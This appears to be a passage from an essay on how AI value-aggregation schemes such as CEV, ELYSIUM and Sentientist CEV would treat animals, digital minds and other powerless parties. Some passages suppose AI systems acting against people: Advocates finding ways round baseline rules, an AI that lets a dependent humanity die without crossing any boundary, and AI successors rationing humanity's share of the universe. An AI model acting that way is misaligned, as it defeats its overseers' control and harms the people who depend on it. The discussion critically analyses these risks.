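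Making concessions to win protection for others can still be better than failing to protect them. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it voted £20 million to compensate the slave owners and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Many people now find this shameful, though the money probably made the law easier to pass. Similarly, an activist could think animals have a right to protection and still be glad of a procedure that lets her secure it by conceding something in return.

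### When the majority wants to hurt someone

Bargaining for protection fails if the majority gains too much from the harm. Yudkowsky calls this the "selfish bastards" problem. In his scenario, 90% of humanity is content to hurt artificial people, while the people sponsoring the AI are among the other 10% and are appalled. The majority would enjoy owning artificial people as slaves so much that, even in a parliament, a strong minority could not offer them enough to give it up.

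He argues that the sponsors would then have no good reason to hand over control. Fairness to the 90% has to be weighed against fairness to the people they would enslave. The sponsors aren't betraying anyone who helped them, because in this scenario the 90% neither supported the project nor allowed it to go ahead.

The AI's builders could look at its plan before running it and cancel it if they disliked it, but they would be tempted to overrule anything unfamiliar. Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks who build a CEV and are horrified that the future it chooses has no glorious deaths in battle. His solution is the contributors' check, which lets the contributors' extrapolated selves decide, weighted by contribution. These extrapolated selves can reject the plan based on everyone's extrapolated values. They can also reject a second plan, which the AI makes after filtering out the parts of people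 that would act without caring about others.

Two further rules are meant to prevent people from responding strategically to the check. When the AI extrapolates everyone, it removes any worry about the check. Otherwise people might adjust their wishes to pass, and the check would influence the future even if it approved everything. When the AI extrapolates the contributors, it removes any thought that rejecting a plan might get them something better, so that they consider only whether the plan is too horrible to allow.

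Yudkowsky describes the filter as poetic justice. Suppose Alice, who contributed nothing, complains that the AI has left out the part of her that would have trampled on everyone else. If she thinks it is acceptable to disregard others, she can hardly object when they disregard her. He would reply "Our own power may not be used against us" to someone who says that fairness requires running the second plan whatever the contributors think of it.

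He suggests measuring contribution by some mix of what a person achieved, what she could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much she did compared with what she could have done, but he doesn't settle the question. These measures can give very different results. A billionaire who gives the project 1% of his fortune may achieve more than a technician who gives it ten years of her life, but she has given a much larger part of what she had. Measuring people against what they could have done would therefore help contributors with little money, but not infants or uncontacted tribes, who contribute nothing on any of these measures. They have an equal vote on the first plan but no part in checking it.

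The check helps victims only if their suffering horrifies the contributors. Contributors who hate slavery will stop a plan that includes it, but if they don't mind what happens to fish, a plan that is terrible for fish will pass.

Builders may care more about animals than most people do, though the evidence is anecdotal. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?*, a 2026 essay for readers who expect AI to transform the world soon, claims that the AI safety community has thought harder about the far future of animals than the animal welfare movement has, and that many people in AI safety have worked on animal welfare. One commenter replied that he rarely sees AI safety people publicly discuss what alignment would mean for animals and often sees them dismiss the subject. The contributors to a large project would also include investors and engineers from outside that community.

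The filter removes the parts of people that don't care about "others", but it doesn't specify who the others are. If they are only the humans in the base, the filter might leave the wish for slaves untouched in Yudkowsky's scenario, since the slave owners might be considerate towards one another. The second plan could then be as bad as the first. If "others" includes anything that can suffer, the filter would protect artificial people and animals much better, but it would also remove part of anyone who could watch a fish suffocate without concern, which might be most people. How well the filter protects the powerless would therefore depend on how its designer defines "others".

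A rejection doesn't always help the weak, either. If the alternative is a world full of artificial slaves, shutting the AI down spares them because nobody creates them, but it leaves animals already on farms in their current conditions. The contributors might also reject a plan for being too generous. If humanity as a whole wanted to make large sacrifices for animals and the contributors found this horrible, the filter would presumably make the second plan no less generous, and they would reject it too.

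### Many people who care a little

The 95 people in the farming example got nothing from the animals' safety. Real people who eat meat often care about animals, but not enough to change what they eat. Even this slight concern can be surprisingly powerful if people act on it together.

Suppose that each of the 95 gains 1 from buying the meat, and that the harm each person's purchases do to animals bothers each of the 95 by 0.02. Someone who stops alone loses 1 and is spared only 0.02 of regret, so she carries on. If all of them stop, each still loses 1 but is spared 95 × 0.02 = 1.9, so all 95 would vote for a ban. The practice, which continued when the majority was completely indifferent, would now end without the 5 carers paying anybody.

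Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. A moral public good is one that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming or to poverty in distant countries. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, credits the name to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and the idea to the economist Milton Friedman. It argues that these goods could determine how most of the future's resources are used.

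The essay describes a hypothetical case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill his galaxy either with simulations of himself, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each values a galaxy of his own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. If each decides alone, he fills his galaxy with simulations of himself. If they all agree to choose the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something he values a thousandth as much, which leaves him a thousand times better off by his own standards.

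A second example adds ordinary needs. There is $100 trillion to spend, and people want basic goods (such as food and shelter), simulations of themselves, and the shared good. Basic goods matter a great deal at first and then less and less. A dollar spent on a person's own simulations is always worth 0.025 to him, and a dollar spent on the shared good is worth 5 trillionths, or five billion times less. Forethought calculates what happens to the money:

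| Who decides | Basic goods | Simulations of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with all the money | $400 | The rest | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each deciding alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people deciding together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When 10 billion people decide together, the shared good gets $10 billion for each dollar that a person gives up. This is worth 0.05 to him, twice as much as a dollar of simulations. With fewer than five billion people, the shared good would get nothing. One person with all the money would never fund it, which is a reason to doubt that a lone ruler would be generous. But this result depends on how much people value having more for themselves. If a ruler wants only a fixed amount for himself, he might spend nearly everything on the shared good, while billions of people deciding separately would each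 satisfy themselves first.

An AI that adds up everyone's utilities would avoid this problem, because it would count all 95 people's regret about each purchase. The problem returns if the AI instead gives each person resources to use as they choose, because each then has a reason to leave the purchases to the others.

Forethought thinks the most reliable remedy is the one governments already use, taxing people and spending the money on what they vote for. Voluntary agreements are difficult even for very intelligent people. If a contract takes effect only when everybody signs, one refusal blocks it. If it takes effect when 90% sign, each person can hope to be in the other 10%, who get the benefit without paying.

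Advanced technology might even make free-riding easier. If people expect to pay according to what they care about, someone could alter his own mind so that he no longer cares, and the organisers would stop asking him to pay. People would have the same incentive wherever those who care about animals have to use up some of their own influence to help them. If the organisers could check people's past values, they could promise to charge everyone who had ever cared, but people might alter their minds before the promise was made.

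Wider concern helps animals only if it is directed at what is good for them. Forethought warns that people might cooperate to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to set aside huge areas of space as nature reserves, which it counts as having no value. Humans might also care most about minds like their own, and create happy human societies when other minds could have flourished more with the same resources. People don't necessarily join the largest group available. A nationalist who values benefits to his nation 100 times as much as a universal good would do better to cooperate with a billion fellow nationalists than with all 10 billion people. Likewise, a person who loves dogs and feels slightly sorry for eels might spend all his money on dogs.

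Cooperation may also not change people's spending much. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, and keep giving that share even when they learn that some charities do far more with each dollar. If people still behave like this after extrapolation, making help for animals billions of times cheaper won't lead them to spend more on it, though the same money might still do more good.

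If a large group can cooperate to get what all its members want, someone else can threaten the whole group with what they all dislike. Forethought doesn't expect such threats to leave the group worse off overall, but thinks they could be bad for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. For example, if members cooperate to protect animals, someone might threaten to hurt animals unless the members pay.

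### Would reflection make people care more?

Much of the optimism about animals comes from the hope that reflection would widen people's concern for them. According to Moret, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that human preferences already include animals' well-being, so a machine that planned further ahead than we do might treat animals well enough. Russell also doubts that humans have reason to build a machine that cares more about animals than they do.

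Moret argues that those without a vote can't safely rely on the concern of those who have one. He asks us to imagine an AI that extrapolates only men's values, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. Men might decide, given time to think, that women's interests matter as much as their own, but we would still reject the proposal because they might not. He thinks the risk is greater when humans decide for animals, because people tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and most animals and digital minds are much more distant from us than other humans. He proposes extrapolating the values of every being that can feel.

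Moret also thinks we should learn from how humans have used their power so far. Suppose men had kept women in conditions like those of factory farms, causing them unbearable pain and killing nearly all of them before adulthood, for a minor pleasure. We would then trust an AI based on men's extrapolated wishes much less than we do now. Humans have done this to animals, so he concludes that we should lower our expectations of human extrapolation in the same way.

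Factory farming is good evidence of what people will tolerate for cheap meat, but weaker evidence of what they would want if they could have the meat without the suffering. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?* argues that few people would keep the suffering in that case. Brains use energy and do nothing for the taste, so it would be odd if the best way to produce meat required an animal that could suffer. Nostalgic customers would probably want cattle grazing in open pasture rather than a factory farm. In the earlier example, being able to produce meat without suffering would reduce the majority's gain from 1 to 0.1 or less, even if nobody became kinder.

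According to the essay, a foolish rule could still keep factory farms going, for instance if somebody banned major changes to food early on and the ban became permanent. The essay presents wild animals as a greater concern. People might fill other planets with forests and nature parks because they love nature, and copy the predators, parasites and starvation along with the scenery. Forethought counts such reserves as worth nothing, but according to the essay they could contain an enormous amount of suffering. It suggests that people could build beautiful ecosystems without that suffering, perhaps by redesigning the animals as peaceful herbivores, but only if they gave it some thought.

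Some people might not want the redesign even after much thought. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) asks how sure we can be that nobody's extrapolated volition would include leaving parts of the Earth in their natural state. It also describes a hypothetical person who wants to live a pastoral life with live, unmodified animals until the end of the universe. Such wishes don't rest on an obvious mistake that more information would correct. Cheaper meat wouldn't weaken them either, because these people want the wild or unmodified animals themselves.

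Other people care little about animals because they doubt that animals feel anything. According to commenters on the essay about the AI-pilled, Yudkowsky is confident that animals have no moral standing. One says that, on his theory, nothing can feel pain without a self, and a self requires the ability to model one's own mind, which most animals never acquire. The commenter adds that Yudkowsky has suggested babies feel nothing until around 18 months old. Yudkowsky has thought about minds for longer than most people, so his case shows that reflection can narrow a person's concern as well as widen it.

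It also shows how extrapolation might help. The commenter says Yudkowsky holds the normal view that suffering is bad, and would change his mind about animals if shown a better theory of consciousness. If animals suffer and an AI can establish this, his extrapolated volition should favor their interests. But someone who already accepts that pigs suffer and doesn't mind has no such factual error for extrapolation to correct.

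History gives some support to the optimists. *Moral value for sentient animals* describes liberal thought as a progressive expansion of the set of beings who count, starting from privileged male landowners with private armies. It still argues for leaving animals to human concern, because giving them direct moral weight is very hard to do without disastrous or ludicrous results. Many of the groups who gained recognition later could strike, riot or refuse to fight, so their success may show only that they had become hard to ignore. The British law of 1822 against cruelty to cattle is better evidence for the optimists, since cattle could do nothing to bring it about, but Britain still adopted factory farming later.

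There is little direct evidence. The research Moret cites on closeness and similarity describes people as they are, but extrapolation is supposed to change them. The argument about meat relies on a guess about what customers would do in a market that doesn't exist yet. We would learn more than we can from either by running a long experiment in deliberation, with good information about animals and no pressure on participants to defend their own habits, but even that would be a small step towards what CEV assumes. The commenter who complained that AI safety people neglect animals thinks an aligned AI probably would care about animals because some humans do, but he objects to relying on such a shallow argument when so much depends on it.

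Reflection could save the animals in the farming example without converting most people. If it raised the number of carers from 5 to 17 out of 100, their combined loss from the practice would be 85, while the other 83 people would gain 1 each, so a procedure that sums utilities would stop the practice. Reflection could also weaken the concern of those who care now. If the original 5 carers came to object only a third as strongly, their combined loss would fall to about 8.3, and the practice would continue even if each of the others gained only 0.1.

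## Would the weak get only a separate part of the future?

The 17 carers can stop the farming practice only because the AI chooses one policy for all 100 people. If it instead gave each person a hundredth of the land to farm as they pleased, the practice would end on 17 plots and continue on the other 83, no matter how strongly the 17 objected.

An AI could settle almost any disagreement in one of two ways. It could blend everyone's wishes into a single outcome, so that each person has a little influence over everything. Or it could give each party control of a separate share of the future's resources or territory, instead of a say over the whole. CEV does some of each. It would protect everyone from being turned into paperclips, but it would let each person choose their own pizza toppings, which gives each of them control of a small separate share. Even this modest division affects animals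 that get no share, such as the pigs killed for toppings.

A weak group might prefer a separate share of the future. A tribe of 200 will hardly ever win a vote among eight billion people, but it may never need to if it has a forest where only its members vote.

### Boundaries and what they protect

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong, replied to Cederborg's argument against any AI that does what a group wants by saying that the volition of humanity need not put the group's values ahead of each individual's. He suggested that an AI could draw boundaries between individuals and between small groups, and apply each party's values more strongly inside its own boundary. He compared these boundaries to private property, homes and countries, and called the idea a simplistic sketch.

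Cederborg answered that his worst case already contained billions of separate places, each designed to torment one heretic, so dividing the world protects people only if each of them controls the part they live in.

*«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) uses boundaries to explain where a disagreement point comes from. Critch defines a boundary as whatever physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a yard or a national border. Many people fall back on their homes when talks fail, and they can count on this only because the other side won't follow them there and burn the home down.

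Critch finds a party's fallback by first asking whether the party has a physically strong barrier around it. If it doesn't, he asks whether some convention protects it. If neither does, he asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing which party each would be.

A large state's army is enough to protect it. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal, have the surrounding sea and drive visitors away with arrows, but they depend mostly on an Indian law that forbids people to approach. A cow's skin is a weak barrier, and convention allows people to cut it. Only the veil of ignorance could help her, and only if the people behind it think they might turn out to be cows.

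In a comment on Critch's post, Nesov imagined talks that break down in stages. If a deal would cross somebody's boundary, the parties move a step away from trade and towards conflict, then try again from tighter and less comfortable boundaries. A country that loses its farmland can still bargain from its cities, but the Sentinelese have only one island, so they would quickly run out of tighter boundaries to fall back to.

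### A private world for every human

*The ELYSIUM Proposal*, by the pseudonymous writer Roko (2024), divides the future about as finely as possible. ELYSIUM stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". Every human gets an AI called an Advocate, which represents that person's extrapolated volition and builds a personal utopia to suit it. People who want to live together can pool their resources. A few baseline rules apply everywhere, including "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and a ban on using a utopia as a weapon. An Advocate can create new minds only if they enthusiastically consent to being created.

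Roko argues that separation removes most of the reasons for conflict. He says people who live far from everyone else need few police, because most crimes depend on opportunity and people rarely start vendettas against someone on another continent. He grants that some people have wishes about the whole universe, but thinks these matter less to them than local wishes, such as having their own volcano lair. He expects more trouble from haggling over what rights people should have in one another's utopias.

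The size of each utopia depends on how the AI divides the resources. One participant in the discussion of *The ELYSIUM Proposal* thought that an aligned superintelligence might skip the bargaining and divide computing power equally, giving a refugee as much as a head of state. If the parties bargained over territory instead, the same rules would turn their power into shares of it. The tribe with nothing to fall back on, which got a tenth of the unit under Nash's rule, would get a tenth of the territory and no say over the rest. Under the Shapley value, it would get no territory.

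None of these writers proposes confining the weak to a small part of the future while the strong run the rest. Nesov and Critch don't allocate territory to anyone, and Roko would give every human a separate world. The idea that the weak would get only a small part is an inference about what would happen if shares followed bargaining power.

The closest thing to an explicit proposal comes from some discussions of the long-term future, in which all of humanity is the weak party and accepts a bounded part of the universe from its AI successors in return for survival. For this to work, the AIs need some reason to offer the deal, the part has to be large enough for people to flourish in, and something has to stop the AIs from taking it back later, when humans have even less to bargain with.

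### Eight billion shares of the stars

The value of a small share depends on what its owner wants. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that probes could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at half the speed of light, or 2 × 10²⁰ at 99% of it, before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of reach. Divided equally among eight billion people, that is 750 million stars each at the lower speed and 25 billion at the higher. The Sun alone gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity now uses.

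Consider four people with equal shares. Ines wants a comfortable house, a garden and a very long life with her family. Omar always wants more, but each doubling of his resources matters as much to him as the last, so his utility is logarithmic. Leo wants as many copies of himself as possible, and his utility is linear in resources. Mara wants no animal to suffer anywhere. The table shows what each would have as a percentage of the most they could hope for, counting Omar's doublings from one star.

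| | One star | An equal share | Every reachable star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Omar | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Leo | almost nothing | 0.00000001% | 100% |
| Mara | depends on the other owners | depends on the other owners | 100% |

Ines does as well with an equal share as she would if she ruled the universe. This is true even if she is the least powerful person alive, provided that she gets her share and nobody takes it away.

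Leo gets almost nothing by his own standards. He would trade his 750 million stars for any chance better than one in eight billion of getting every star. But he has no special complaint about dividing the stars, since any procedure that treated eight billion Leos equally would give him the same number on average.

Unlike the others, Mara loses influence over the suffering she wants to prevent. She can keep her own share free of it, but nobody was going to make animals suffer there anyway. If one owner in a thousand lets animals suffer, eight million owners do so, and she has no say over the 6 × 10¹⁵ stars they own. A blended procedure would give her a little influence over all those stars, and her allies' influence would add to hers. Division also brings back the difficulty with moral public goods, because each owner decides alone.

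Getting only a separate part of the future is worst for people who care most about what happens to others. A poor woman who wants a quiet life may gain a great deal from her own share, while an equally poor woman who has spent her life campaigning against slavery would live comfortably but could no longer do anything about slavery elsewhere.

Some things also can't be replaced with stars, such as land on Earth. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, or slightly less than two hectares per person. If there are 200 Sentinelese, an equal division would give them 150 billion stars, which they have never asked for, but only 3.7 square kilometres of land. Their island is about 60 square kilometres, so they would lose about fifteen-sixteenths of it.

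Respecting existing boundaries would let them keep the island. It would also let a billionaire keep his ranch and leave a landless labourer with no land on Earth. So weak groups that have nothing would do better if the division started from equal shares, while those that have one irreplaceable thing would do better if it started from existing boundaries, provided someone is willing to respect their claim to it.

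### Living inside somebody else's share

Critch lists "people can do whatever they want in the privacy of their own homes" among the norms that protect people's fallbacks. This norm works well between neighbours, but it may not work well for a child or a dog in one of those homes, because it also stops outsiders from coming in to help them.

The main objection to separate shares is that they protect whoever holds one but leave anyone who has to live in somebody else's share exposed. ELYSIUM's utopias are for mankind, so animals don't get one, and neither do minds that people create after the division.

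This can go badly even if the owner isn't cruel. The forum essay describes, for example, a person who wants a pastoral life among unmodified animals until the end of the universe. It imagines an unusually lucky outcome, in which a laboratory builds an AI that follows humanity's CEV. The builders leave out vetoes because they know people can exploit them. They accept that a small percentage of people will use their own allocation of resources in ways that others find unpalatable. They also can't shut the AI down and start again, because their competitors are close behind.

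A share of the future that is tiny in space can still contain an enormous number of lives if it lasts long enough. The pastoralist who gets his valley doesn't wish the animals any harm, but he wants them as they are, with parasites and hard winters. If 1,000 wild mammals live in the valley, and each lives for two years on average, 500 of them will die every year. Over a billion years that is 500 billion deaths, many of them from hunger, disease or predators, in one valley around one of his 750 million stars.

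Under a blended procedure, other people's dislike of the animals' suffering would count against it, and a few determined people might stop it. Under a division, their dislike would have no effect in parts of the future that belong to others. The essay suggests that most people would give up the suffering in exchange for something they value more, and that happy animals would probably far outnumber unhappy ones, though its writer didn't find that very satisfying.

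Created minds are in a worse position, because their owner can decide what they are like. In Cederborg's objection to ELYSIUM, a man called Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he wants an ethical AI to have built his utopia and believes an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic. Bob's Advocate isn't allowed to torture anyone, so it creates OldSteve, a version of the man Steve could have become. OldSteve believes he has a duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically, then suffers horribly for reasons internal to his mind.

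The Advocate has followed every rule. Cederborg presents this as a way of hurting Steve, who is horrified because he regards OldSteve as himself in some sense. But OldSteve is the one who suffers, and he has no share to retreat to and no Advocate of his own.

Roko raises a milder version himself. He imagines a man who fills a volcano lair with catgirls whose only purpose is to be his concubines. They consent to this, though a world designed for them would suit them better. He expects that most people, given the resources, would want to fill a utopia with others who rank below them. He sees no neat line between this and abuse, and can only suggest requiring informed consent, perhaps with a test of how much of a being's life is miserable.

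Consent is poor protection for a mind whose maker can choose what it will agree to. A worker's consent to a job is informative because the employer didn't design the worker to want it. Roko objects that a ban would deprive the catgirls of an existence they would have enjoyed. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be wronged by never existing, but even if someone can, it doesn't follow that their maker may give them whatever life he likes. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that some digital minds might have grounds for claiming moral or political status, and that current human norms won't always fit them. The catgirls might therefore have a claim to part of the lair in which their owner keeps them.

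### Could common rules protect them?

One reply is to keep the shares but put a boundary around each being as well as each property. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, has a favourite goal of this sort for an advanced AI, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* as "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". He prefers this to teaching an AI human values, which he considers far more ambitious. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, an interviewer summarises him as meaning mainly the boundaries around humans, and to some degree those around plants and animals, and perhaps nations and institutions.

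If the pastoralist's cow has her own boundary, he can't slaughter her just because she lives on his land. But the boundaries then conflict, since a nation contains the farm and the farm contains the cow, and someone has to decide which takes priority. The word "existing" would also exclude the catgirls and OldSteve, unless the AI extended its protection to new minds as they appeared.

Protecting boundaries stops intrusion but not neglect, which kills many of the weak. Dalrymple accepts that his approach could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably couldn't ensure that people don't die of cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* imagines an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, although the AI hasn't crossed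 any boundaries. The compiler answered that if the AI had agreed to support people, withdrawing would be theft. This may cover adults who made an agreement, but an infant has made none, and she will starve if people leave her alone, even though nobody has crossed her boundaries.

Predators are another difficulty, because a wolf that eats a deer crosses the deer's boundary. If the AI stops all predation in the valley, the pastoralist no longer has the unmodified nature he asked for. If it allows predation, the rule protects deer only from humans.

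Cederborg also doubts baseline rules more generally, because humans would write them and an Advocate much cleverer than any human would look for ways around them. He compares this to locking an AI in a box, and argues that if it matters that the AI stays inside, it is better not to build one that wants to get out. He would rather control which wishes the Advocates adopt, as with his rule about preferences concerning other people. Roko answered that the AIs enforcing the rules could be as powerful as the Advocates. But Cederborg had assumed perfect enforcement, and OldSteve suffers even though no rule is broken.

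Roko then suggested that the rules might come from an AI-assisted negotiation when people set up ELYSIUM. Any such negotiation needs its own disagreement point. Cederborg claims that there is no baseline that billions of people can all be regarded as having accepted in advance.

Secrecy could make matters worse for the beings inside a share. Roko proposes a "cosmic block", which would let people hide themselves from other utopias except for a few specified tests, such as a check for torture. In a later version, Bob's Advocate would not know that Steve existed. Cederborg thinks this would require deleting so many memories, including those of every conversation about Steve, that it would be hard to extrapolate anyone properly. The more immediate problem for the beings inside is that the block would hide them from outsiders who might have cared about them. The tests would be their only protection,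 and a test for torture would not help them because OldSteve would pass it.

### Exits and inspections

In the discussion of *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko cites a remedy from Scott Alexander's essay on Archipelago, an imagined world of many self-governing communities under a common government. Because a child in an abusive community may not know that leaving is possible, the common government has strict laws on raising children and sends a representative to teach every child about the other communities and how to ask to leave. Roko would also have OldSteve taught this and given the choice to leave.

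Cederborg replies that OldSteve already has all the information he needs. OldSteve suffers because of how his Advocate designed him, and another lesson wouldn't change that. Lessons are much better suited to human children, who might well leave if they knew they could. A cow couldn't understand the lessons, though an inspector could visit her and judge whether she was in pain.

A mind also needs somewhere to go if it leaves. If the AI has already assigned every star to one of eight billion humans, a mind that escapes from one owner has to depend on another. A designer could require anyone who creates a mind to give it a small share of their stars, which would be a small loss for someone with 750 million. The mind could then live apart from its maker, as long as its maker couldn't design it never to want to leave.

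Inspectors and compulsory shares would protect the weak fairly well by limiting what owners control. But the more of these rules a designer adds, the more the division resembles a blended outcome, in which everyone's wishes decide what may happen on everyone's land. People who wanted a separate share to escape other people's opinions will object, and the designer has to decide whose objection counts.

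### Could people trade for their protection?

Goldstein and Salib have more confidence in trade. In *Liberalism Forever*, they defend markets under democratic government as the best way to manage the far future, even one with advanced AI and settled galaxies. They argue that the initial division of resources need not determine the final one, because people sell resources to whoever can make the most valuable use of them. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel began with huge advantages, and neither dominates its world market today.

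Goldstein and Salib are sceptical about dividing space equally among everyone. Very small pieces make it costly to assemble enough for a large project, and any single owner can hold out for more. They say that clear, medium-sized properties tend to work best, even if they go to whoever arrives first. First come, first served would suit Ines if someone took pity on her, but people without spacecraft would get nothing to trade with, and a market meets only the wishes that someone can pay for. Goldstein and Salib recognise that wealth and welfare can diverge, and they rely on taxes and transfers to correct this, though a cow would receive a transfer only if someone else voted for it.

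Trade gives Mara a way to act outside her own share. If she divided all 750 million of her stars among the eight million owners whose animals suffer, she could offer each owner about 94 stars to stop. If Leo were one of these owners and his animals took up only one star, he would probably accept. He wants copies of himself, and 94 stars would hold far more of them than he would lose by stopping.

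The pastoralist would refuse. He already has 749,999,999 stars that he doesn't use, so another 94 would mean nothing to him. Trade can rescue animals only from owners who always want more. In the comments on Critch's post, Daniel Kokotajlo made a related point about a bargaining rule that relies on side payments. The rule assumes that extra money is worth roughly the same to people however much they have, and he doubted this would hold for superintelligences deciding what to do with the cosmos.

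Roko also suggests what he calls a simulated war on narrow issues. If you object to a computation in someone else's utopia, you can stop it by giving up as many resources as the owner is spending on it. The AI then destroys both amounts. Roko hopes people will prefer to negotiate, since both sides lose.

If the same rule applied to valleys, Mara could stop all eight million of them for eight million stars, about 1% of what she has. This might protect animals well if the owners could not start again on another star. If they can, she will run out of stars after about 94 rounds, while each owner will still have nearly everything. She would need many allies as patient as the owners.

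The rule would also put weak humans in danger. Cederborg imagines ten people who need very little and dislike nine of their neighbours. The ten can give up nine shares to destroy all nine of their neighbours' shares, and live comfortably on the one that remains. On a larger scale, a contented 55% of humanity could burn 45% of all resources to wipe out the other 45%, and still have a tenth of the universe. Roko would ban threats, as countries ban protection rackets. Cederborg answers that these people would be happy to carry out the act without threatening anyone first.

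Goldstein and Salib picture many planets governing themselves under basic constitutional rules. Federations above them would impose weaker requirements the more planets they covered. This leaves room for many kinds of human societies, but an animal on an isolated planet would rely on the weakest rules for protection, since the people most likely to object to its treatment would live elsewhere.

### Territory for animals, or a reserve for humans?

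Animals could also hold shares themselves. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue for something like this in *Zoopolis* (2011), a work of political philosophy unrelated to AI. They treat domesticated animals as fellow citizens of human societies, and ownerless animals that live among us, such as pigeons and squirrels, as residents with fewer rights and duties. They regard wild animals as sovereign communities with a right to their territory, so humans may not colonise it and must limit the damage that their roads and pollution do there.

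The pastoralist's valley might look exactly like such a territory, but he can change it whenever he wants. He can drain the marsh, bring in more wolves because he likes to hear them, or turn the whole valley into a golf course. A government that keeps a reserve for visitors has similar freedom. In a sovereign territory, the land belongs to the animals whether or not anybody enjoys looking at them, and people who want it for something else have to show that the animals' claim has ended.

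Someone would have to hold this share for the animals, because they can't go to court or instruct an Advocate. The sacrifice for humans could be trivial. If each of eight billion people gave up one of their 750 million stars, wild animals would have eight billion stars.

It is less clear that this would be good for the animals. In an objection to *Zoopolis*, the philosopher Oscar Horta argued that most wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully, because many species produce far more young than can survive. He thinks their communities are more like failed states than competent ones, so respecting their sovereignty may mean leaving them to a disaster. Extending wilderness across eight billion stars would multiply any suffering it contains.

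Donaldson and Kymlicka allow outsiders to help in limited ways that don't take over the animals' way of life. A trustee acting for the animals could therefore vaccinate them or feed them through a terrible winter, and would be accountable if this did more harm than good. The pastoralist has no such duty, and the rules of a separate share let him keep his winters hard if he prefers them that way.

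## What happens if animals and digital minds are given votes directly?

A trustee who looks after wild animals on stars set aside for them has no say in what people do to animals elsewhere. Moret's proposal, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, would give animals a say in this by extending CEV to every being that can feel. A hen would then count in her own right, whether or not any human cared what happened to her.

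### Whom the proposal includes

Moret would include anything with more than a negligible chance of being sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. That covers humans, many animals and possible digital minds. He doesn't require certainty, because some chance of harming a being is worse than none.

This is a good reason not to hurt a being that might feel pain, but not yet a reason to give that being a vote. You can avoid kicking a robot that might be sentient without letting it help choose the government. Moret therefore also needs to show that beings without a vote are in serious danger.

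Under Moret's rule, the AI acts at each moment on the extrapolated volitions of all beings that exist at that moment, so future beings get a vote once they exist. He rejects the simpler rule of satisfying everyone who would exist after the AI acts, because an AI following it could create vast numbers of minds that want something trivial, give it to them and ignore everybody else. Under his own rule, existing voters decide which minds come next, knowing that the newcomers will vote too.

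That stops the AI from adding minds to change the result, but it may not stop the voters from doing so. If 51% of them want to fill the galaxy with temples, they could ask for a billion new minds that also want temples, and the other 49% would never win again. Moret expects extrapolated voters to see that handing control to large numbers of worthless minds would be a mistake. But a majority that does this to stay in power isn't making a mistake by its own standards. Yudkowsky's original coherence rules, unlike a majority vote, would let the 49% block the plan.

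### Would votes prevent vast suffering?

Moret's main argument is that a human-only CEV has a non-negligible chance of leading to astronomical suffering, meaning far more suffering than Earth has ever contained. Risks of this kind are often called s-risks. People might take wildlife to other planets on purpose, or carry microbes there on a badly cleaned spacecraft, and these microbes might eventually evolve into animals. Researchers might simulate human history or evolution in enough detail that the simulated people and animals could feel. Someone might also run cruel simulations for fun.

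He adds that animals and digital minds are easier to hurt on this scale than humans, even if people cared about them equally. Keeping a large population of humans miserable takes work, because they try to seize control of whatever is hurting them, improve their lives, stop having children or kill themselves. Miserable wild animals keep breeding without anyone's help. Humans can also say that something hurts, but people may never be sure whether a fish or a program is suffering.

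If the victims had votes, their opposition would count as soon as they existed. Moret thinks this would make it almost impossible for the AI to cause or allow astronomical suffering. His case is strong when the suffering lasts a long time. In the pastoralist's valley, a thousand mammals could vote against one man's preference for hard winters. His case is weaker for minds that exist only briefly. If a program suffers for a second and ends before the AI has counted its vote, a billion such programs in a row could suffer without affecting a decision. Existing voters could foresee this and forbid it, but the programs would then depend on other beings' concern, as they do under ordinary CEV.

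Moret doesn't estimate how likely any of these disasters is, and his paper describes others that his proposal might cause. An AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. An AI that cared less about them would have less reason to create them. A programming error could also reverse the AI's goal and make it seek the opposite of what every sentient being wanted. These accidents also have a small chance of being enormously bad, so the size of the stakes can't settle which proposal is safer. That depends on the probabilities, which nobody has a good way to compare.

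Moret accepts that his reasons could be outweighed. He also worries that pushing to include animals when some of the people in charge strongly prefer a human-only CEV could provoke a backlash and leave animals worse off. Anyone who builds such an AI will probably have to deal with people like that, so this is a large concession. He concludes that his proposal would be better than CEV if it worked, but that it is unclear whether anyone should try to implement it.

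### What would a hen want if she knew more?

Under Moret's proposal, the AI would build a detailed model of each mind and make the changes to the model. A hen, for example, would stay as she is, while her model would learn more and think for longer. The AI would then look for what all the models agreed on. Moret argues that if this is possible for a human mind, it should be possible for a simpler one. A hen can't reflect on her values, but humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions unaided either.

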